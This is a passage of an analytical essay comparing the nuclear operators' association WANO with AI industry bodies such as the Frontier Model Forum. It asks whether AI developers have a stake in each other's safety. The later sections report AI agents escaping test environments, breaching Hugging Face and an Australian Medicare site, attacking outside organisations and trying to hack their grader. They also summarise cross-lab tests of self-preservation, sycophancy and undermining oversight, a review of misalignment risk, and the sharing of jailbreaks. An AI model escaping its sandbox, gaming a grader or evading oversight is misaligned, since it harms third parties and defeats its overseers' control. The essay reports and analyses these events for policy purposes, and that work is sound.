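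WANO's narrow remit is only a partial excuse. A 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France prompted European countries to strengthen their plants against extreme natural events. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that Japanese operators knew about this and that TEPCO could and should have upgraded Fukushima Daiichi. WANO's reviews covered the use of operating experience, so a reviewer could have asked what TEPCO had learned from Blayais. TEPCO also had preliminary simulations from 2008 suggesting that it had seriously underestimated the tsunami risk, but it did not follow them up and told the regulator only on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

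TEPCO later admitted to "arrogance and overconfidence" about its safety measures. Its people had believed that announcing a new risk would lead regulators and local communities to demand excessive precautions and perhaps long shutdowns. Its nuclear department had also considered running the reactors as much as possible to be management's most important challenge. Those managers would have seen a high capability factor as a success, and WANO's index also counted it as one.

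TEPCO's case complicates the argument from shared stakes. Fear of losing money and permission to operate is supposed to make operators more careful, but at TEPCO it gave people a reason to keep quiet about a danger. The International House of Japan (2026) cites the US National Research Council's conclusion that the lack of a strong safety culture was an important contributing factor in the Fukushima accident.

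INPO found, however, that many other plants had been about as ready for a severe accident as Fukushima Daiichi, and that the industry as a whole had not been prepared for such extreme conditions. Reviewers from those plants would have found much of what they saw at Fukushima Daiichi normal. INPO also warned against using hindsight to suggest that different actions by the staff could have completely prevented the accident. That is fair to the staff, who were working in the dark after the tsunami, but it doesn't excuse the TEPCO managers who had not acted on the 2008 simulations.

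Japan's regulator failed as well. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2014) cites a Japanese parliamentary investigation that found the regulator knew TEPCO had not dealt with the tsunami risk but did not make it do so. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. WANO relies on national regulators to enforce minimum standards while it encourages operators to exceed them. WANO did not examine the plant's design, so it did not push TEPCO to improve its defences either.

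The other operators understood that they had a stake in TEPCO's safety. William Cavanaugh, then WANO's chairman, told members in 2007 that the risk to their business depended on the safety of their own plants "but also on that of your colleagues". The industry had also shared the warning from Blayais, as it had failed to do with the warning about relief valves before Three Mile Island. But nobody effectively pressed TEPCO to pay for flood protection.

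### Stricker's proposal

Laurent Stricker, WANO's chairman in 2011, publicly criticised the industry within weeks of the accident. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) summarises an interview he gave to the journal Nature, in which he said the industry had been overconfident. WANO had applied the lessons of earlier disasters to the way plants operated, but not yet to their design. He wanted safety assessments to consider a reactor's surroundings, including how many people lived nearby, and the possibility of simultaneous accidents at several reactors on one site.

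He also proposed that WANO should no longer have to keep the areas for improvement identified by reviewers secret if the operator made no progress on them. The threat of disclosure could only press operators to fix weaknesses that reviewers had recorded, so it would not have helped with Fukushima Daiichi's flood defences unless WANO had also widened its remit.

*A stronger need for safety, a stronger need for WANO* (Stricker, 2012) lists the reforms that members adopted that October, and the proposal is not among them. Stricker was still warning in 2012 of complacency among some operators and isolationism among others. In June 2012 WANO's president, Vladimir Asmolov, went further and called for the public release of peer reviews. Jacques Regaldo, who succeeded Stricker as chairman, told Nuclear Engineering International in 2013 that this would not happen soon. He also declined to share the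 results of a review of WANO's own offices.

WANO did agree in September 2012 to exchange some information with the IAEA, including the recommendations in its reports on important operating events. It also promised greater "visibility and transparency". Prozesky explained in Nuclear Engineering International in 2018 that visibility meant promoting WANO to outsiders, while transparency meant sharing information among its members.

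### The reforms of 2011

WANO responded to the accident quickly. Within six days it sent its members a report with recommendations, and all of them replied, according to a later presentation by Stricker. In April it set up a commission, whose recommendations the members unanimously approved in Shenzhen in October. WANO turned them into 12 projects. They included the more frequent plant reviews, corporate reviews and compulsory ratings that are now part of its regular work, along with several changes that dealt more directly with what had gone wrong in Japan:

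| Subject | Change after Fukushima |
|---|---|
| Severe accidents | Members assess their own plans, equipment and training |
| Help in an emergency | Each regional centre has staff on call and can ask other members for experts |
| News of an accident | WANO sends chief executives a short factual report |
| Spent fuel | Reviewers check whether the plant can respond if its storage pools lose cooling |
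| Design | Reviewers check how the operator manages the features that safety depends on |

WANO needed many more people to carry all this out. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2013 that WANO expected to have nearly 400 staff by the following year, up from 170 in 2011. In 2015 WANO said it had made enough progress on ten projects to close them. By 2018, according to Prozesky, it had delivered all 12, and members had made about 6,000 safety improvements. WANO was reporting on its own work, and the number of improvements doesn't measure how much any of them reduced the risk of an accident.

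The design project was the most difficult. In 2013 WANO still had not settled its scope and said that it needed to be "very thoughtful and selective" about what to evaluate. It eventually chose the limited approach in the table, which rules out recommending changes. A team at Fukushima Daiichi could therefore have asked what TEPCO had done about the 2008 simulations, but could not have told it to build a higher wall. When Nuclear Engineering International asked Prozesky in 2016 whether WANO would now have noticed the problems there before the accident, he said only that it would have "a better chance".

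This limit is partly practical, because WANO's members run reactors and mostly don't design them, and national regulators already decide whether a design is acceptable. Self-interest may also have made operators reluctant. If WANO told one company to build an expensive sea wall, the reviewers' own employers might have to build one too.

Governments imposed many of the physical changes after Fukushima. GAO found that regulators in all 16 countries it examined had taken steps to strengthen safety. Several now planned for accidents at more than one reactor on a site, and many were focusing on emergency equipment such as backup generators. Regaldo and Ken Ellis, WANO's managing director, welcomed the mandatory upgrades. WANO can therefore claim only part of the credit for any improvement in flood protection.

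### Russian and Ukrainian members at war

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the main nuclear operators of both countries, Rosenergoatom and Energoatom, belonged to WANO's Moscow centre. Energoatom had already begun to move away from it, agreeing at WANO's general meeting in London in October 2019 that the Paris centre would carry out its peer reviews from 2022, as World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reported. The chairman of the Moscow centre also signed the agreement.

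Russian troops captured Chernobyl on the first day of the invasion and Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, on 4 March. In a statement that day, WANO (2022) backed seven IAEA principles, which called for intact buildings, reliable outside power and staff who could make decisions without undue pressure. WANO asked for "no interference of any kind" with the operator's work. NucNet reported that WANO was also worried about supplies and about tired and stressed staff.

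Petro Kotin, the head of Energoatom, asked for much more in a speech to the board of the Paris centre. He wanted WANO to let his company work through Paris or Atlanta, create a new centre for operators of Soviet-designed pressurised water reactors, and consider closing its Moscow centre. He also asked for official appeals for a no-fly zone and for a ban on Russian forces within 30 kilometres of nuclear sites, and for urgent missions to Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia without the Moscow centre's involvement. Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia’s nuclear terrorism* describes the speech.

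WANO granted the first request quickly. On 31 March its board transferred Energoatom and all its plants, including Zaporizhzhia, to the Paris centre, the company announced (Interfax, *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center*, 2022). The separate organisation that looks after the closed Chernobyl plant followed in July and complained that the Moscow centre had never condemned Russia's actions (Chornobyl NPP, *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, 2022).

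However, WANO kept the Moscow centre, which was still one of its four regional centres in February 2026. By contrast, the EUR Association, in which European utilities agree on requirements for new plants, suspended Rosenergoatom's membership because of the war. WENRA, an association of European regulators, stopped inviting the Russian and Belarusian regulators in spring 2022.

In October 2022 WANO's board passed a resolution to preserve "WANO unity" in supporting Zaporizhzhia and to ensure that no member's plant became isolated from the industry. World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia* quotes Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, saying that WANO would normally have scheduled a peer review at once but could not send people until it knew they would be safe. The head of the IAEA, an intergovernmental agency, had already visited the plant the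 month before. In India, by contrast, WANO had kept up its contacts while the American regulator's were suspended.

WANO has backed the IAEA's calls for a protection zone around Zaporizhzhia and an end to the shelling there, but has been careful not to assign blame. Its statement for the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl in April 2026 mentioned "military activity" near nuclear plants, including around Chernobyl, without naming Russia. Regulators from 38 countries were more direct in November 2026, when they called on Moscow to stop its attacks, according to UNN's *Regulators from 38 countries warn of the risk of a nuclear accident in Ukraine this winter* (2026).

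On safety grounds, WANO was probably right to keep its Russian members. They run many reactors, and operators in other countries still use Russian designs. Expelling them would have ended WANO's reviews of their plants without making Zaporizhzhia any safer. WANO's avoidance of naming Russia is harder to defend on those grounds, unless the Russian operators would have left if it had named their country. Ukrainian operators had reason to feel that WANO was treating the attacker and the victim alike.

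Peer pressure was unlikely to resolve the dispute over Zaporizhzhia, because the Russian government, not a plant manager, decided to seize the plant. The first head of the Russian company that took it over had previously run Balakovo, a nuclear plant in Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*. He came from the same industry as WANO's reviewers and would have known its standards. The environmental group Bellona argues, in a summary in nuclear-news' *ROSATOM report* (2026), that Rosatom, the state corporation that includes Rosenergoatom, increasingly serves as an instrument of Russian policy. An accident at Zaporizhzhia would probably hurt Rosatom's business abroad, but this stake did not stop the Russian state from taking the plant.

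WANO continues to help the plants that Ukraine controls, within the limits of martial law. Energoatom (2026) reported that its South Ukraine, Rivne and Khmelnytskyi plants had completed WANO-style self-evaluations at the end of 2025. WANO's new performance monitoring was due to start at three Ukrainian plants during 2026.

Zaporizhzhia's six reactors have produced no electricity for more than four years. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy says the plant has lost all its outside power 12 times since the invasion. According to Newswav, Energoatom's current head, Pavlo Kovtoniuk, says Russia lacks some of the equipment and spare parts to run the plant and would risk an accident if it restarted the reactors; Rosatom denies this. Russia's regulator has licensed Units 1, 2 and 6 and is reviewing Unit 3, according to nuclear-news' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026). The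 plant's Russian managers expect the Unit 3 licence in March 2027 but say they will restart a reactor only when conditions are safe.

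## What industry forums of AI developers do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, without waiting for an accident like Chernobyl. The forum is a non-profit safety body for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It publishes guidance, funds research and gives its members a private channel for warning each other about certain dangers. It resembles the information exchange that nuclear operators agreed on in 1989 more than the peer reviews they added later, because it does not send one company's staff to inspect another.

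### Members, board and money

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. Its *Publications*, a dated list of its output up to the summer of 2026, shows no new member since. All six members are American companies.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must build or deploy frontier models. The Forum's *Our mission* counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a developer some months behind the leaders could qualify. The Forum's *Membership* requires an applicant to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for dealing with those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's release. The applicant must also support outside research and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

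The Frontier Model Forum's board consists of representatives of its members. Its *Annual Report* for 2024–25 lists six, at least four of whom worked in policy or public affairs. The chief executives on INPO's board can replace a plant manager, but a head of policy usually can't order a laboratory to hold back a model. Around the time of its founding, the Forum also promised an advisory board with members from diverse backgrounds, according to its *Our purpose*. Its current description of its governance mentions only the members' board and the executive director, Chris Meserole.

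The Forum is registered as a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations, but like WANO it does not lobby. Members' fees pay for it. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which would fund few inspections of companies this size.

Much of the Forum's work is written guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, mostly on biological risks, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems and "frontier AI frameworks". Such a framework is a company's own plan for severe risks, including which capabilities it would consider dangerous and what it would do about them. The Forum has also helped run the AI Safety Fund, which its founders and several philanthropists set up with about $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its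 second. One grant paid for a 322-question test of how well a model can help people solve practical problems in virus research.

Unlike INPO, the Forum leaves it to its members to check whether they follow its guidance.

### What members tell each other

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum's staff had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They had first tried something simpler, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards.

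The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting autonomously.

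Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use information shared through the forum only for safety and security. The forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. For example, a company may use a rival's warning to create a test for its own model or training data that closes a known safety gap in it, but not to build a better product. Nuclear operators had less need for such limits, because most utilities could not take each other's customers.

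Members have used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum has also used the shared material to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it said that the first year had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it did not say what they were, how many warnings members had sent, or which members had sent them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, had already said that the details of how members used the agreement were unclear.

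So outsiders can't tell whether some members receive information without sharing any. Free riding is probably a smaller problem here than in the repair programme example, because a warning about a jailbreak takes little effort to send once a company has found it. But companies may hold back because the warning also reveals a weakness in their own model to competitors.

The agreement allows members to share information but, unlike WANO's charter, does not require them to. Damage done by an AI agent without any attacker could fall under the Forum's categories, as a flaw or a case of model autonomy, but the Forum's examples are mostly about attacks and misuse. Neither of its 2026 updates describes a member telling the others about an accident with its own system. Warnings of that kind did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl before the accidents there.

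In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum cites nuclear power and aviation as industries that have worked on similar problems. It distinguishes sharing among companies from incident reporting, which it defines as formally notifying a government after an event that meets a set threshold. In slides for a government workshop that month, the Forum says it has no part in mandatory reporting. It thinks near misses belong in voluntary channels, and it warns that companies will hold back if sharing information with each other can trigger a duty to report it to the authorities.

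WANO makes much the same argument for keeping its reviews confidential, and it's plausible in both cases. But secrecy among AI developers keeps information from more people, including regulators, whereas nuclear regulators can often read WANO's reviews. In May 2026, the Forum was still only exploring how to share information with governments.

Competition law also makes companies cautious, as FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington national security institute, explains. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, but they made an exception for information that reveals important business details or affects prices. Data about how customers use a model could do both. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance. Even so, in testimony to Congress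 in June 2026 (the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*), Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export law allow companies to share.

### Cooperation against copying

The channel's best-known use has been against competitors outside the Forum. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect "adversarial distillation". Adversarial distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers in breach of the stronger model's terms of service.

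The Frontier Model Forum treats the copying of models as a safety problem. Its *Adversarial Distillation* explains that a copier can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) adds that once such a copy is openly released, attackers can use it without worrying about safeguards. Both points are reasonable, but the companies also lose money when somebody copies their models. FDD notes that many leading Chinese models, some of them allegedly trained on Western ones, are cheaper or free.

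The commercial motive makes this weak evidence that AI developers feel a stake in each other's safety. Three companies with the same competitors would want to stop the copying even if they thought each other's models were safe, or didn't care whether they were. But it shows that fierce rivals can set up a working exchange within a few years when they have a common interest. The Forum's members used their exchange to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, whereas WANO's Western founders used theirs to bring in the Soviet ministry.

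### Tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

The closest that AI developers have come to a peer review was in the early summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of the external safeguards that would normally have interfered with the tests, and both published the results that August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse, trying to preserve themselves and undermining oversight. It found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. Every model from both companies except o3 flattered users to some degree, and sometimes went along with delusional beliefs.

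OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke invented facts. OpenAI's models answered more of these questions and got more wrong.

These results need some care, since each company had developed its tests on its own models and knew their quirks better than its rival's. Some of the situations were also quite artificial. The exercise was still useful because, as in WANO's reviews, people who do the same work look for different things. Neither company did best on everything, which makes it harder to dismiss the results as marketing.

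But OpenAI and Anthropic examined only each other's products. Neither sent a team, as WANO would, to see how the other's staff decided that a model was ready for release, protected it from theft, or responded when a test went badly. The exercise also excluded unreleased models, which a company's own staff may already be using. Both companies called it a pilot, and neither was obliged to repeat it or to let the other check what it had fixed.

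In return, the public could read the findings, which is almost never true of a WANO review.

### METR's review and the statement on cryptography

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closer to inspecting a developer's reasoning. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

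METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed. A WANO team also sees what a plant would not show the press. METR, however, published its conclusion, and its reviewers did not work for a competitor. But the review depended on Anthropic's willingness to be reviewed, and no industry-wide agreement obliges AI developers to accept such reviews.

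Developers can also act together without examining each other. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They informed the American government before the announcement and withheld their methods. Under the Forum's agreement, such an ability would count as a capability of concern. Coordinating over the harm their models could do to others is valuable, but neither company learns from it whether the other's laboratory is well run.

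### The Forum and WANO compared

| | WANO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Operators of civil nuclear plants, weak ones included | Frontier developers with a record of safety |
| Who belongs | Every operator in the world | Six American companies |
| Access to members' sites | A team for about three weeks, every four years | None |
| Ratings | A confidential score from 1 to 5 | None |
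| Follow-up | A team returns after two years | None |
| Mishaps | Members agreed to report them in detail | Members may share some kinds of information |
| Sanctions | No fines or closures; pressure from colleagues | No power to fine a member or stop a release |
| What outsiders see | Very little about any one plant | Published guidance, but not what members share |

The Forum and WANO differ in whom they admit. This may matter more than the Forum's lack of inspections, which it could add later, as WANO did. WANO wanted the Soviet ministry as a member because the ministry's reactors were dangerous. The Forum requires a company to show that it takes safety seriously before joining, so a developer with poor safeguards can't join, and one that doesn't want to meet the condition can stay out.

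There are good reasons for the condition. Members send each other working methods for breaking their models, and they would stop if they did not trust every recipient. Nuclear operators took less risk when they exchanged safety information, because knowing how to fix a relief valve does not help anyone attack a reactor. Without the condition, a lax company could join for its reputation, as some chemical companies apparently did with Responsible Care. The condition might also encourage a developer to improve so that it could join.

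The Forum seems to recognise the problem. In February 2026 it announced that it would pilot its information sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. A sensible compromise would be to share ordinary warnings widely and dangerous details with a smaller group. The Forum already takes a similar approach to biological tests. A 2025 brief sorts results into those that companies should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep to themselves.

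### Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese body with close links to the government. They promised, among other things, to have teams responsible for safety, to test their models by attacking them and to be more open about what the models can and can't do. Much of this resembles earlier promises by Western companies.

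Developers from both China and the United States signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and all six of the Forum's present members. They promised to publish their plans for severe risks and to say at what point they would consider a risk intolerable. But these were promises to governments and the public, and they did not create an association with staff, members' meetings or a way for engineers in Beijing and San Francisco to warn each other.

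The Forum does not fill this gap, since it has no Chinese members. Its agreement restricts sharing to companies it trusts, and some of its members accuse Chinese developers of copying their models. An American company that sent a Chinese competitor details of a jailbreak would also have to consider export law. WANO's founders got around similar obstacles by keeping to technical questions about running power plants. AI developers would struggle to find an equally neutral subject, though methods for stopping an out-of-control agent might be nearly as neutral.

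### A standards authority modelled on FINRA

The most ambitious plan for an industry body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted the industry to pay most of the cost because the body would need "world-class technical talent" and a lot of computing power, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

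The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised the president against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The companies then decided to go ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September, citing unnamed sources, that they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

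The proposed body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Found AI Safety Body* (Li, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of its planned work. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. A centre in the US Department of Commerce already does some of this, but several members of the group doubted that it had the resources.

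This would go well beyond the Forum. Certified auditors would address the main weakness of early Responsible Care, which was that nobody checked whether companies complied. An incident-reporting rule would come closer to what WANO's members agreed to in 1989. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued similarly in September that accidents were unavoidable and that the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting about them".

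The planned authority would resemble FINRA only in part. The law requires American brokers to belong to FINRA or a similar body. A federal agency oversees FINRA, which can fine brokers or bar them from the business. The planned authority would have no government backing, and its founders had not set out any enforcement powers by late September. INPO has the NRC's backing, but an AI company that ignored the new authority might face only bad publicity.

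Membership was also undecided. The working group did not expect the first assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though their models could come under the standards later if they reached a certain level of capability. An authority that began with the three companies that designed it would inspect the developers most willing to be inspected. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. His worry is fair because the companies that set a costly standard would also compete with those that must meet it, a problem WANO's members rarely had.

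Others doubt that any voluntary body is enough. Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules instead. According to Li, a person who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes answer public concern by creating a new institution, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The working group had also considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder, as a possible scientific adviser. Appointing her would add expertise but make it harder for METR to criticise the authority as an outsider.

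### Insurance on the nuclear model

Cristian Trout draws a different lesson from nuclear power in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout wants the law to make frontier developers liable for catastrophes their models cause, and to make them insure against that liability. The liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove negligence, and exclusive, so they would claim from the developer and not from its suppliers or customers. It would also be capped. Nuclear law in many countries has all three features.

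Trout argues for compulsory insurance because a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns. A company that would go bankrupt anyway has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay for. Competition makes this worse, because the developer that most underestimates a danger is the most likely to release the dangerous model. Since insurers would have their own money at risk, Trout expects them to study how accidents could happen, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and even lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done. He does not think insurance would replace regulation.

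An insurer would avoid some of the difficulties AI companies have in inspecting each other. It does not sell a competing model, so a developer could show it confidential work with less fear of losing customers. It could also charge developers more for bad practice instead of relying on embarrassment. But it would have to set premiums for disasters with no past claims, and a miscalculated premium could reward a company with worse practices. Nuclear insurers could consult INPO's ratings, but insurers of AI developers would have to pay for inspections themselves or persuade the industry to set up a body to do them.

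## Whether AI developers have a comparable stake: the argument premise by premise

Anyone who argues from WANO that AI developers should care about each other's safety has to accept five premises:

1. The public and governments would blame an accident at one developer on AI in general.
2. The other developers would lose more from the accident than they gained from their rival's fall.
3. Developers can reduce each other's risks without giving away trade secrets or breaking competition law.
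4. They will do so before a disaster.
5. The weakest and most distant developers would join.

Developers have a shared stake only if blame for one company's disaster spreads to its rivals and harms them. Whether they could do anything useful about it depends on the remaining premises. Western nuclear operators in 1989 met every condition except acting before a disaster, as Marshall admitted in Moscow.

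### Does the blame spread?

In experiments, people tend to generalise from one AI system to others. For *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had about 720 Americans read about an assistant at work, described as either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it did nothing wrong. Participants who read about the sabotage thought worse of that kind of assistant in general, and the effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and people. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. One bad AI still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but one bad human did not lower their opinion of humans in general.

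These were short invented stories, and the participants judged the morality of AI systems, not of the companies that make them. Someone who thinks worse of AIs in general may still switch from one company's chatbot to another's, or oppose new regulation.

The events of 2026 are a better guide to what governments do. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most from May or June.

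Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June, during a test run that involved researching public spending on medicines. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent reached aggregate Medicare statistics and file names, and that OpenAI had no indication it had reached patients' personal details. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, and officials were furious about the delay, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

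On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for a dedicated AI regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The review that followed the breach also suggested making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct implications minor.

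These rules would apply to Google and Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, which makes this the clearest example of spillover from the year's incidents. After a small accident at one company, Australia planned expensive duties for all of them, much as American utilities faced stricter rules after Three Mile Island. But Australia's government was already taking a harder line on AI before the breach, according to The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026). The breach probably sped up the rules and made them tougher, but some rules might have come anyway.

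The European Commission's plans are much weaker evidence that regulators will blame one AI developer for another's accident. The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, and could fine each up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. But Anthropic had disclosed its own accident, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, so the Commission would be investigating each company for what it did itself. An investigation of Google or Meta because of OpenAI's breach would be stronger evidence. So far the Commission has only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and legal experts doubt that the EU's AI Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during tests.

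On 12 November four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful acts by AI systems, as well as the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. The plaintiffs want the same order against all five companies, whatever each one's record. That is consistent with people blaming AI in general, but it is limited evidence, because a few determined plaintiffs can file a suit and they could have quoted the executives' warnings without any accident. The lawsuit will be much better evidence of a spillover loss if a judge grants the order, or if the companies agree to costly changes to avoid one.

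Government concerns about one AI developer may also have affected another. In his newsletter post *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Parekh (2026) writes that in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, then restricted OpenAI's as well. If officials restricted OpenAI because of their concerns about Anthropic, a rival lost its permission to operate faster than anything that happened after Chernobyl. But officials may equally have had separate concerns about each company.

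People also distrust AI for reasons that have little to do with accidents. Amodei thinks opposition to data centres is "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Democrats who won back Congress in November stress the need for regulation, but it is hard to say how much of this comes from the agents' break-ins rather than from worries about jobs. It is similarly hard to say how many of the reactor orders that American utilities cancelled after Three Mile Island were cancelled because of the accident.

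Meanwhile, AI companies kept gaining users. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with more than 800 million for ChatGPT about a year earlier. Google's Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to over 1 billion in a year, according to its parent company, Alphabet. This growth is little help in predicting whether governments will punish the whole industry. Households kept using electricity after Chernobyl, but nuclear operators still lost a great deal because of how regulators, voters and investors responded.

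Share prices are less useful here than they were with utilities, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Google, Meta and Microsoft have large businesses besides AI, so a small effect would be hard to find in their prices. In November, Swenson still described AI as a source of stock market gains, so investors had not turned against the industry as a whole. Polls that asked the same question before and after July would help a lot, as the Finnish surveys did for Chernobyl.

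So governments seem willing to make rules for every developer after one developer's accident. It is still unclear how much those rules would burden the other developers.

### What rivals would lose and gain

AI developers may also gain customers when a rival has an accident. In the invented example of the repair programme, an accident at the weak plant cost every other operator £50 million, so halving a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk was worth £25,000 a year to each. Suppose instead that the companies are AI developers. New rules after the accident still cost each rival £50 million, but each also wins customers worth £80 million from the company that had the accident. Each rival ends up £30 million better off, so the repair programme would lower its expected profit by £15,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to contribute.

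More generally, if a rival would lose *r* and gain *g* from an accident, a repair that lowers the accident's yearly probability by Δ*p* is worth Δ*p* × (*r* − *g*) a year to that rival. The table uses the same repair programme throughout.

| Invented case | Each rival's loss | Customers gained | Net loss | Yearly value of the repair to each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities that can't win each other's customers | £50m | £0 | £50m | £25,000 |
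| AI developers, moderate accident | £50m | £80m | −£30m | −£15,000 |
| AI developers, severe accident | £200m | £80m | £120m | £60,000 |
| AI developers, moderate accident, with shared compensation | £90m | £80m | £10m | £5,000 |

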